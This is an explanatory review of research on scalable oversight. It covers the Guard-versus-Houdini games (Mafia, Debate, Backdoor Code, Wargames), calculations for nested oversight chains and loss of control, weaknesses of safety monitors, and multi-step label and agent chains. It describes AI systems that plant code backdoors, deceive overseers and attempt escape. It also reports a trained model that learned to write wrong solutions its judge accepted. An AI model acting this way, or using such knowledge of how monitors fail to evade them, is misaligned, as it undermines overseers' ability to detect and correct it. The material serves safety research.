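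The Narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the players. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers and their own writing. The Narrator also repeated details across transcripts, and the same fictional scientist appeared in 12% of them.

The Houdinis' line could be flat just because the Narrator cannot tell an excellent plan from a good one, so that better planning wins no extra games. Engels and colleagues offer another explanation, that all the models used much the same mix of strategies. They tried to make Houdini skill matter more by using a stricter Narrator and capping the number of actions, but the results hardly changed. Their main caveat is that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

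The monitor also has an advantage that a real overseer might lack, because the opening text, which both players read, reveals that the AI has a hidden agenda.

| Game | Repetitions | Guards' ratings as capability rises | Houdinis' ratings as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Not stated | Rise | Rise more slowly |
| Debate | 20 questions from each of four datasets | Rise on three datasets | Flat |
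| Backdoor Code | 225 programs | Rise slightly | Rise steeply |
| Wargames | 50 games per pair | Rise | Flat or rise slowly |

### Designing a task that favours the overseer

Engels and colleagues advise giving Guards both a head start and a steeper slope than Houdinis. A head start alone can be misleading. For example, Guards might lead equally capable Houdinis by 300 points on a task at a general Elo of 1100, but gain only half a point of skill for each extra point of general Elo while Houdinis gain two. The lead shrinks by 1.5 points for every point of general Elo, so it is gone at 1300, and at 1500 the Guards are 300 points behind. A developer who tested only models rated around 1100 would think the task was safe.

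Backdoor Code and Debate illustrate the two approaches. In Backdoor Code, hidden tests make the Houdini's job hard, which gives Guards a large early lead that shrinks against better programmers. In Debate, the Houdini faces an opponent that improves at the same rate, which keeps the slope low. Debate's approach looks more useful for a long chain, provided the debaters really oppose each other.

### Chatbot votes as a measure of capability

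All these slopes depend on general Elo, which is based on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors learn the models' names only after voting. This prevents them from voting based on reputation, but it doesn't ensure that they judge ability well.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), another project that rated models by human votes, a model's rating correlated strongly with the length of its typical answer (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The ratings' correlation with scores on two mathematics competitions was 0.10 for one and −0.30 for the other. Correcting for style narrowed the spread between the best and worst of ten models by more than 40%, from 365 points to 208. Ten models is a small sample, but a gap that depends this much on style is a poor measure of intelligence.

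Developers can also inflate their ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. That difference is within the margin of error for each rating, so a developer who published only the higher one would gain points by chance. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 or 20 versions added between 50 and 100 points (the paper gives both figures).

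Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of data from the site. When this data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19% and 20% of the site's data. These two companies made the top four models in the oversight study.

If the strongest models' ratings were 50 points too high, the study's 274-point range would actually be 224 points, and the fitted slopes would be nearly a fifth too shallow. The Guards' and Houdinis' lines share the same horizontal axis, so both would be too shallow by about the same factor, and Guards would still have gained more than Houdinis in three of the games. The exact slopes are less certain, and any estimate for a chain relies on them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and call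 the ratings a reasonably reliable but imperfect proxy.

### Instructed and trained deception

The Houdinis deceived because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues write that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this for every model on their list because many were proprietary. A model that refuses the role, or only partly adopts it, gets a low Houdini rating for reasons unrelated to its ability.

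Training can also teach a model the weaknesses of one particular overseer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, which was not trained further, accepted its answer. The two models initially solved about the same share of the problems. The trained model soon overtook its judge, then learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, though nobody had told it to deceive. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

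Kenton and colleagues largely prevented this by adding a critic, trained at the same time, that argued against each solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic check of the final answer replaced the judge. The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured length. Without a limit, its criticisms kept growing and it won on almost every problem.

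The flat debater line in the 2025 study applies to debaters that were not trained to win. Against a fixed Guard, a trained Houdini could have a considerably higher rating than a prompted one with the same general Elo. Developers could train the Guard too, so the net effect on a real oversight step is hard to predict.

### What monitors miss when nobody names the problem

The model of chains treats a Guard's skill as a function of its general ability. Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026) tested whether more capable safety monitors make better use of the evidence they are given. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, checked an AI service with many customers. In each case, a customer asked for a piece of personal data, and the monitor had to decide whether the reply contained someone else's data.

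Some leaks are impossible to spot from a single conversation. If the service gives a customer another person's address, the reply looks just like a correct one. Xu's starting point is a limit that applies to every monitor, however capable:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies it approves. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different leaky and clean conversations look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinguishable). When TV is 0, no monitor can do better than random guessing.

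Xu then made the leaks obvious, for example by having the service give a blood type when a customer asked for a delivery address. TV was now 1, and a simple 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Each fell 30 to 49 points short of what was possible, and the shortfall had no detectable link to capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). With only nine models, the test could have missed a small or moderate effect.

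Adding one sentence of instruction made a much bigger difference. When Xu told seven of the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the request, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. If those figures were win rates in an oversight game, the gain would be about 220 Elo points. The added sentence made no difference when leaks were truly invisible, as the limit requires. Monitors needed more evidence in those cases, and a second run of the same request, with a rule for comparing the two replies, raised average accuracy from about 50% to 90%.

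The experiment does not refute the upward trend in Guard ratings in the 2025 games, because it involved no adversary and only one narrow type of leak. But it suggests that part of a Guard's rating depends on its instructions. In Backdoor Code, for example, the Guard's prompt already listed several warning signs. By improving those instructions, developers could raise the rating of every Guard in a chain at once, at almost no cost.

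Xu's results also show why the lack of clean programs in Backdoor Code matters. On cases that no monitor could decide, Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean replies. Although neither could tell leaks from clean replies, a game made up only of leaks would give Sonnet a high Guard rating for tending to block and Llama a very low one for tending to approve.

### Evidence from newer models

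No published study appears to have repeated all four games on 2026 models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a review of research on how safety problems change with model size, cites only the 2025 study for the link between oversight success and the capability gap. Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where AI models compete, may provide newer data on Werewolf, a game closely related to Mafia. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that the site had added Werewolf.

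Debate has received the most follow-up research. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. The stronger model proposed an answer, and in the debates a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs, including the two named here, and made no difference in the other two.

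The judge's general capability did not predict which pairs would benefit from debate. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to rule out other differences between the models. If it holds, a Guard's chance of winning depends on the other models' abilities as well as the Guard's own rating.

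The debates run by Carro and colleagues had equally uneven effects on judges' accuracy. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Human judges improved from 41% to 58%, on topics chosen so that about half the judges began with a false belief.

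## The 2025 estimates for whole chains

Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates for whole chains without running any. They had models play single games, fitted lines to the resulting ratings, and put those lines into the chain formula. They assumed that every future Guard and Houdini would fall on the fitted lines and that no line would level off. They also caution that real steps may depend on one another, which the formula does not account for.

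The abstract of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports success rates for a final Houdini 400 points of general Elo above the starting Guard. Each rate below is for the best number of steps. The last column shows the domain Elo lead that would give a Guard the same chance of winning a single game.

| Game | Calculated success of the best chain | Equivalent lead in a single game |
|---|---|---|
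| Debate | 51.7% | 12 |
| Mafia | 13.5% | −323 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | −382 |
| Wargames | 9.4% | −394 |

In an even game, where both sides gain one point of skill per point of general Elo, a Guard 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time without a chain. The best chains in Backdoor Code and Wargames do only slightly better.

The Wargames figure is low even though Guards in that game improved faster than Houdinis. A single step is no more likely to succeed than the best chain, so the final Houdini must lead the starting Guard by at least 394 points of domain Elo. How much of that lead comes from the general gap depends on the Houdinis' slope, which is uncertain. If Houdinis gained a quarter of a point of domain Elo for each point of general Elo, the general gap would account for only 100 of those points. The other 294 would separate the starting Guard from a Houdini of equal general ability,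 meaning that the starting Guard is bad at this game.

The estimates depend on where a chain starts as well as how many points it spans. In Wargames, Guards improve faster than Houdinis, so a chain across the same 400 points would succeed more often if it started with a more capable Guard. In Backdoor Code, such a chain would succeed less often, because the Guards' early lead shrinks as both sides improve.

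The calculation also leaves out the repairs that a real chain would need. In the formula, a Houdini caught planting a flaw becomes the next Guard and does its best to catch the next system. A company would want to retrain or replace such a system before the next inspection. The games don't measure how often that would work, so the four figures cover only detection.

### How the best number of steps changes with the gap

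Engels and colleagues plot the best number of steps in each game against the general gap. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where the Guards' line is steeper, the best number rises as the gap widens. Backdoor Code has a middle range of gaps, which they call a "Goldilocks zone", where two steps are best. Beyond that range, one step is best again. They give exact numbers of steps in the text only for Backdoor Code.

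Two invented games show how these patterns arise. In the first, Guards start level with equally capable Houdinis, but gain one point of skill for each point of general Elo while Houdinis gain half a point. In the second, Guards start 500 points ahead of equally capable Houdinis, but gain only half a point while Houdinis gain one and a half. The second game has the same general shape as Backdoor Code.

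| General gap | Guards improve faster: best number of steps | Success | Houdinis improve faster: best number of steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 36% | 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 1 | 24% | 2 | 38% |
| 800 | 2 | 12% | 2 | 1.9% |
| 1600 | 4 | 8.3% | 1 | 0.002% |

In the first game, a wide gap leaves room for intermediate systems that are much better Guards than the starting one. At a gap of 1600, the four steps succeed 24%, 50%, 76% and 91% of the time. The whole chain is still unreliable because its first two steps are hard, but it succeeds eight times as often as a single step, which succeeds 1% of the time.

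In the second game, the Guards' lead over equally capable Houdinis shrinks by one point for every point of general Elo and disappears after 500 points. With a gap of 800, the intermediate system is 400 points above the starting Guard, and Guards still have a small lead at that level. If the gap is 1600, the intermediate system is 800 points above, where Houdinis are well ahead. It would lead the starting Guard by 700 points of domain Elo, so inserting it adds a contest that the Guard almost always loses. Engels and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Backdoor Code, where the Houdinis' line starts lower than the Guards' and climbs faster.

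Even when two steps are best, the second can add too little to justify building and testing an extra system. At a gap of 800 in the second game, two steps succeed 1.9% of the time and one step succeeds 1.7% of the time.

### Debate and the value of a guess

A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so a chain of guesses succeeds 25% of the time with two steps and 12.5% with three. If the best Debate chain has two steps, its 51.7% success rate means that its judges win about 72% of their debates, well above chance. If it has one step, the judge barely beats chance. Either way, developers who skipped the chain and decided the final debate by coin toss would succeed half the time, 1.7 percentage points less than with the best chain.

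Engels and colleagues write briefly that the success rate in Debate settles at about 50% as the gap widens, because a random judge is right half the time. But their formula has no floor at 50%. It gives a judge who is 400 points behind a one-in-eleven chance of winning, which is much worse than random guessing.

Guessing can affect the formula's result only through the fitted ratings. Judges who guess win about half their debates against any opponent, so the fit gives them roughly the same rating as the debaters. The debaters' line is nearly flat, so much more capable debaters are rated almost the same as weak ones. The formula therefore gives about 50% at any gap. If the debaters' line were perfectly flat, one step would always be best, so the best number of steps can rise with the gap only if the line slopes slightly upwards.

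The April 2025 post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* states that success in its games quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1000 points. The authors' paper contradicts this for Debate, so the statement can apply at most to the other three games.

The rules of Mafia and Backdoor Code suggest that random players would often win, although Engels and colleagues also say that such players almost never win the other games. In Mafia, if everyone agreed to draw lots, random removals would give the villagers their 47% chance of winning however clever the Mafia member was. In Backdoor Code, a Guard that answered at random would catch half of the working backdoors and would also win whenever the Houdini failed to produce one.

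By the estimates of 13.5% for Mafia and 10.0% for Backdoor Code, the Guards therefore do much worse than chance. A skilled deceiver could cause this by talking villagers into removing one another, or by writing a flaw that makes a program look especially clean. But the formula would predict it even without such deception, because it lowers the Guard's chances in a straight line as the gap widens. A developer who knew that a Guard was outclassed could replace its verdicts with coin tosses and win about half the games.

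Coin tosses would be useless as oversight because they would approve half of the backdoored programs and reject half of the honest ones. A Guard could win about 50% of these games without having learned anything about the system it oversees, so future tests would be easier to interpret if researchers reported how far each Guard exceeds chance.

### Beyond the tested models

The headline estimates extend to a gap of 400 points, which is 126 more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models tested. A chain that started with the weakest model would end with a Houdini rated 1503, compared with 1377 for the strongest model. If the chain started with the strongest model, every Houdini in it would be more capable than any model in the study.

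A small error in a slope has a larger effect the further the line extends. For a single step across a gap of 400 points, the formula might give a 10% chance of success. If the true slope of the Houdinis' line is 0.2 higher than the fitted one, the Guard is another 80 points behind and succeeds only 6.6% of the time. If the slope is 0.2 lower, the success rate is 15%. Across a gap of 1000 points, the same error shifts the Guard's position by 200 points, which changes the odds by a factor of about three.

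Engels and colleagues quote their estimates to a tenth of a percentage point, without a range. Their paper contains what looks like an earlier draft of the same passage, which gives 9.8% for Wargames and 51.4% for Debate. The small differences between the two sets of estimates suggest that minor changes to the fit matter little. They don't show how much error comes from extending the lines beyond the tested models, since both versions do that.

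The assumption that no line levels off could bias the results in either direction. If the Houdinis' line in Backdoor Code flattens once they always produce a working backdoor, the estimate for a wide gap is too pessimistic. If the Guards' line flattens first, intermediate systems will make worse overseers than the formula predicts, and the estimate for a chain is too optimistic. In the earlier draft, Engels and colleagues also replaced slightly negative slopes, which they considered noise around a flat line, with zero.

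It is also unclear what a gap of 400 points would mean for future systems. On Chatbot Arena, voters prefer the stronger model's answer ten times out of eleven when the gap is that size. That is a large difference between two chatbots, but voters might prefer a superintelligent system's answers no more often, since they can reward only the quality they notice. To apply the estimates to newer models, developers would need ratings for old and new models from the same calculation, because a change in method, such as a correction for style, can widen or narrow the gaps.

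### From a chain's failure rate to the Compton constant

Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence in a single use of a nested chain. To estimate it, they want ratings from more realistic tests, such as ones in which an AI system does useful work under security measures designed to stop it from causing harm. They write that the success probability from their formula would serve as the estimate, but the Compton constant as they define it is one minus that probability.

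Estimates of the probability of losing control of AI differ widely. According to the paper, Alan Turing and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton considered loss of control the default outcome, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered the risk negligible. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated 10% to 20%. In the story about Arthur Compton, the calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

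Subtracting the four success rates from 100% gives failure rates of 48.3% for Debate, 86.5% for Mafia, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames. These are not estimates of the Compton constant, even for systems 400 points above their overseers, because they apply only if the Houdini wants to escape and nothing else would stop it. Suppose a chain fails 90% of the time against systems that try to defeat it, there is a 10% chance that the systems try, and other safeguards, such as restricted internet access, stop half of the resulting escapes. The chance of losing control is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5%. The games don't provide the last two factors, but halving either one would lower the result as much as halving the chain's failure rate.

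### Repeated chains and the half-life of control

Developers would probably use a chain more than once, for example whenever they built a new generation of systems. If one failure means that people lose control for good, even a small risk adds up. With $p$ for the failure risk of each chain and $\tau$ for the time between chains, Engels and colleagues give the probability that people are still in control after time $t$ as

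$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

The control half-life is the time at which this probability has fallen to one half:

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each chain has a 10% risk of failure, the half-life is $\ln(0.5)/\ln(0.9)$, or about 6.6 chains. The next table gives the half-life for other risks.

| Failure risk per chain | Half-life in chains | Half-life with one chain a month |
|---|---|---|
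| 10% | 6.6 | 6.6 months |
| 1% | 69 | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 693 | 58 years |
| 0.01% | 6931 | 578 years |

At the failure rate calculated for Debate, the half-life is 1.05 chains. In the other three games, the first chain would be more likely to fail than succeed, so a half-life has little meaning.

The half-life depends as much on the interval between chains as on each chain's risk of failure. For a half-life of 100 years, that risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,700 if chains ran monthly, but only below 1 in 145 if they ran yearly. Engels and colleagues point out that wise policy and system design might greatly reduce how often people take the risk. A developer who cannot make a chain safer could still lengthen the half-life by introducing new generations less often, though each generation might then be a larger jump in capability and make the chain riskier.

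The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from one chain to the next. That is plausible if each new chain starts from the last system people came to trust, because the general gap then stays about the same. If every chain starts from the same original Guard instead, the gap widens each time. If the risk is 1% for the first chain and doubles with each later one, the probability of still being in control falls below one half after six chains, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. Even with a constant gap, the risk would change if Guards and Houdinis improved at different rates.

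### The 90% figure in the press

In May 2025 the press reported a much higher estimate for superintelligence than any in the paper. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which draws on a report in the Guardian, said that Tegmark had carried out calculations similar to Compton's and found it 90% likely that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity. The article shows no calculation, and the figure does not appear in the paper's main text. Tegmark had already posted a personal estimate of more than 90% on X on 30 April.

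The 90% figure is best treated as Tegmark's own judgement, because no published calculation appears to connect it to the paper. The failure rates of 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames are close, but they depend on a gap of 400 points, which has no special connection to superintelligence. The same method gives 48.3% for Debate at that gap, and nearly 100% for Backdoor Code and Wargames at a gap of 1000.

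PC Gamer's account also differs from the paper on Compton's original estimate. It gives slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times lower than the paper's 3 in 100,000.

Tegmark's proposal to companies doesn't depend on the 90% being right. He wants every company that builds superintelligence to calculate the probability of losing control because, he said, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He also expects political pressure to act on the results if several companies use an agreed method. That method would have to specify the game, the starting Guard and the general gap. Otherwise a company could report a failure rate of 48% instead of 91% by testing its overseers in Debate instead of Wargames.

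## Experiments that ran several steps in sequence

The estimates for whole chains come from a formula fitted to single games. To see how a chain behaves, researchers have to run one, feeding each system's output to the next. Several groups have done this, mostly for reasons other than oversight. Some used labels from weak models to train stronger ones, and others had language models work through a task in stages.

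### Passing labels up through intermediate models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, includes an early chain of this kind. The paper studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents an AI system whose work people cannot judge.

A small model was trained on correct answers and then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. One copy of a larger model was trained on those labels, and another was trained on correct answers to show what the larger model could do with perfect supervision. Success was measured as the share of the gap between the small model's score and the second copy's score that the first copy closed. If the small model scores 60%, the copy trained on its labels scores 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers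 scores 80%, that share is one half.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Large models nearly always outperformed the small models that had labelled their training data. On the language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On human preferences, models usually recovered about 10%. On chess puzzles, they sometimes recovered more than 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the smallest models supplied the labels.

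In chess, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest. This made three rounds of training, each of which trained a model on labels from the next weaker one. The method recovered more of the performance gap than training the strongest model directly on the weakest model's labels, especially for larger models. In preliminary tests, it produced only small gains on the language tasks and none on human preferences.

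An invented example shows why the tasks differ. Suppose a weak model scores 40%, and an intermediate and a strong model would score 60% and 80% with correct answers. Each step recovers part of the gap between the supervising model's score and the score the next model would reach with correct answers. If a single step from weak to strong recovers 20% of the gap, the strong model reaches 48%. If two shorter steps recover 50% each, the intermediate model reaches 50% and the strong one 65%. But a long step sometimes worked better than a short one on the language tasks. If the long step recovers 50% and each short step 30%, the strong model reaches 60% in one step and only 56% in two. The formula for oversight chains has the same trade-off between the number of steps and how well each step works.

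The strong models copied some of their weak supervisors' errors, agreeing with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger models copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and an extra training term that rewarded confidence in the model's own answers reduced the copying further. On the language tasks, when the gap between the weak and strong models was widest, that term raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues warn that future systems may model human behaviour so well that they imitate people's mistakes more easily.

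OpenAI counted the chain of intermediate models among several "signs of life" in *weak to strong generalization*, a summary for a wider audience. The paper, however, concludes that simple chaining will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

### A chess chain with a filter

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested a longer chain, again with chess puzzles. It started from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which found the right move only 6.9% of the time even after some training on 10,000 solved puzzles. This model labelled puzzles for a larger model, which labelled puzzles for the next, up to a model with 14 billion parameters. The models in between apparently had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion.

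At each step, a small neural network filtered the labels. It took the labelling model's internal activity at the last token of an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers trained it on answers to puzzles whose solutions they knew. They then applied it to new puzzles, kept the 50,000 answers with the highest estimated probabilities, and trained the next model on those. The models without a filter trained on 50,000 randomly selected puzzles.

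The table gives the percentage of new puzzles that each model solved.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfiltered step from the 0.6-billion model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One filtered step from the 0.6-billion model | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| One filtered step from the 8-billion model | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
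| The puzzles' official solutions | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest model, chaining alone added 1 percentage point, filtering alone added 6, and the two together added 10. Chaining therefore added about four times as much with the filter as without it. Some of that benefit came from a better source of labels at the last step. A single filtered step using labels from an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been through the chain reached 46.1%, about halfway between the 44.1% from filtering alone and the 48.2% from filtering and chaining together.

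The filtered chain's lead over a single filtered step also grew with length, from 1.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion. Without the filter, the lead shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0. Leike and colleagues had worried that one agent's mistakes might lead to larger ones in the next. That did not happen in this chain, though the evidence comes from one family of models on one task. The paper's significance tests compare single filtered steps with official solutions. They do not compare chains with single steps, so the unfiltered chain's final lead of one point may be noise.

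### What the filter passes on

The smallest model gets most puzzles wrong, so a random sample of its labels is mostly wrong too, while about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. Yet after training on the unfiltered labels, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 38.1% of puzzles, more than five times the accuracy of the model that wrote them. This is probably partly because even bad moves can teach a model the correct format. Before any chess training, the models scored zero, often because they failed to write a valid move.

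Cleaner labels can't be the full explanation, because the filtered labels beat the official solutions. The filter also tended to select easier puzzles. To test whether this mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues matched the filter's mix of difficulty but left the labels as unreliable as before. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 27.0% to 29.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38.1% to 35.9%.

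They also kept the filtered puzzles and replaced every label with the official solution, which changed about 5% of the labels. The largest model's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the gain over the official solutions came from the choice of puzzles. A chess engine rated many of the disputed moves above the official ones, so some of the supposed errors were good moves. The last row of the table comes from a different selection of puzzles and is not an upper limit on what a model could learn.

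A training filter can discard every puzzle that the weak model finds hard, but a Guard must judge the particular system it is given, including the hard parts. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and the filter retained only 16.1% of the puzzles. That is plenty for training when puzzles are abundant, but a Guard that could reach a verdict on only 16% of a system's code would leave most of it unchecked.

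The filter also depends on labelled data. Trained on 100 solved puzzles, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 84% with 1,000 puzzles and 96% with 50,000. Filters trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on other sets (92%), but those trained on chess were almost useless on multiple-choice questions (56%). Each new model in the chain also needed its own filter, so the researchers chose chess for its huge supply of solved puzzles.

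An oversight chain is meant to reach systems whose work people cannot check, so known answers would run out towards the top of the chain, where the filter matters most. Developers might train a filter on easier problems and apply it to harder ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this in mathematics, training a filter on a standard collection of easier problems and using it to select from a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to olympiad-level problems. Of the answers the filter kept, 69% were correct. That was enough to train useful models, but a 31% error rate is high for a safety check.

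### Whether step accuracies multiply

The label chains provide little evidence about the independence assumption, because nobody compared their results with a product of step success rates. In August 2026, Lin, Lan and colleagues tested that rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a study of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks over many steps). They grouped unrelated questions into chains of four and counted a chain as successful only if the model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered all four correctly. The model answered either in one continuous conversation or in a fresh one for each question. They ran 150 chains in each condition.

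| Questions | Conversation | Average step accuracy | Product of step accuracies | Chains that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Separate | 79.2% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| School mathematics | Shared | 78.2% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| Trivia | Separate | 73.0% | 28.4% | 28.7% |
| Trivia | Shared | 74.0% | 30.0% | 29.3% |

For trivia, each product is the average accuracy raised to the fourth power. Multiplication predicts the chain's success rate well in three of the four conditions. In the shared mathematics conversations, chains succeeded more often than the product implies, and errors at different steps were slightly correlated (0.089, 95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one weak positive result out of four could easily be chance. With 150 chains, the measured success rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

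This was an easy test for the product rule, since no question depended on an earlier answer. Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores and each action changes what it can do next. In this game, errors were clearly correlated in both models, and beyond the first few steps the product rule always underestimated the probability that every step succeeded. An oversight chain is more like ALFWorld than the quiz, because the system in one step becomes the overseer in the next.

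In the quiz, the model's overconfidence caused much larger prediction errors than dependence did. Its average stated confidence was 90% to 98%, but it was right only 73% to 79% of the time. Multiplying the stated confidences predicted that 65% to 91% of chains would succeed, but only 29% to 42% did. In the shared mathematics conversations, the product of measured accuracies differed from the true success rate by 5 percentage points, while the product of stated confidences differed by 42. Developers who relied on each Guard's own confidence in its verdicts could make the same mistake, and a longer chain would magnify it.

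### When an early error spoils later steps

If each step uses the previous result, one mistake can make every later step wrong. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured this with a simple number task in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. A model receives a number and picks a tool based on whether the number is odd or even. The tool uses a formula hidden from the model to produce a new number, which the model uses for the next step. In one condition, the researchers supplied a correct history before every step, and in the other, the model's earlier mistakes stayed in the history.

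On six-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 57.2% of steps right when given a correct history, but only 17.9% when working from its own earlier steps. Another small model, ALLaM 2 7B, fell from 47.5% to 15.0%. Both lost nearly 70% of their accuracy to their own earlier errors. Three stronger models made few or no errors, so the tasks were too easy to show how well they would handle earlier errors.

Noorain and colleagues then noticed that their scoring had forced much of this result. A step counted as correct only if it matched the official sequence of numbers. After one mistake, a model could not work out the next official number, which depended on the hidden formulas. None of the 869 steps after an error counted as correct. Under such scoring, the chance that a model has made no mistakes so far must equal the product of the accuracies measured with a correct history, whatever the model does after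 its first mistake.

So they rescored the same answers, counting a step as correct if the model applied the rule correctly to the number it had, even if that number was wrong. By this measure, an earlier error lowered later accuracy by 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, with wide margins of uncertainty. Most of Llama's later steps that were counted as wrong under the original scoring either applied the rule correctly to a wrong number or contained mistakes Llama would have made anyway.

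The 2025 model of oversight resembles the stricter scoring because it counts the whole chain as failed once any step fails. This is reasonable for a safety calculation, but the formula cannot show how often a chain would recover through luck or good work at a later step.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) gives a more realistic example of an error that goes unnoticed. Language models decided how to tax 40 invented cross-border sales, a task with five parts, such as choosing the country whose rules apply and looking up the rate. Santos deliberately introduced faults into some runs. When he made a worker time out, the software detected the failure and retried, and accuracy barely fell. When he replaced a correct record with a wrong one in the proper format, with a plausible citation, the automatic checks could miss it. Accuracy fell in every arrangement,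 and it fell most when he had divided the work among many separate workers.

Santos also varied the number of workers, which bears on the best length of a chain. One worker handling all five parts was right in 72% of runs, two or three workers in 83%, and five workers in 77%. The peak in the middle looks like the one in the oversight formula, but with only 40 cases, the lead of two or three workers over five could be chance. The causes also differ. A single worker most often went wrong when determining the country or combining the results. With five workers, 39 of the 46 failures began in the final step, where one worker combined the others' records.

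### Information lost between steps

A chain can also fail even when every step does its job well. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, split mathematics problems into stages and compared two versions of the same pipeline. In one, each later stage saw only the message from the stage before, while in the other it also saw the original problem. The largest difference in their main tests was for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 15.0% of problems in the restricted version and 55.5% in the other. It solved 79.5% in a single call.

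The loss came from information missing from the messages. When a stage listed only the quantities in a problem, later stages could not tell how those quantities were related. Telling that stage to include the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on one benchmark. For Gemma in a three-stage pipeline, the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. Adding text that kept the layout of the problem but almost none of its words did not help.

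The games in the 2025 study give every Guard its full instructions, so their success rates don't account for losses of this kind. In a real chain, an overseer might learn what to look for from the overseer before it, and some of the developers' intentions could be lost as they are passed along. Giving every Guard the original safety requirements would be a simple precaution. The position of a reminder matters, however. On all seven models that Bu and colleagues tried, showing the problem again to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before.

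### Chains without an adversary

None of these studies ran an adversarial chain, in which the systems try to deceive their overseers. The tax experiment came closest, with a false record that Santos planted himself. Otherwise, the models made unintentional errors, which tend to occur in hard cases. A deceptive system would look for its overseer's weak points, and a filter trained on unintentional errors might miss deliberate ones.

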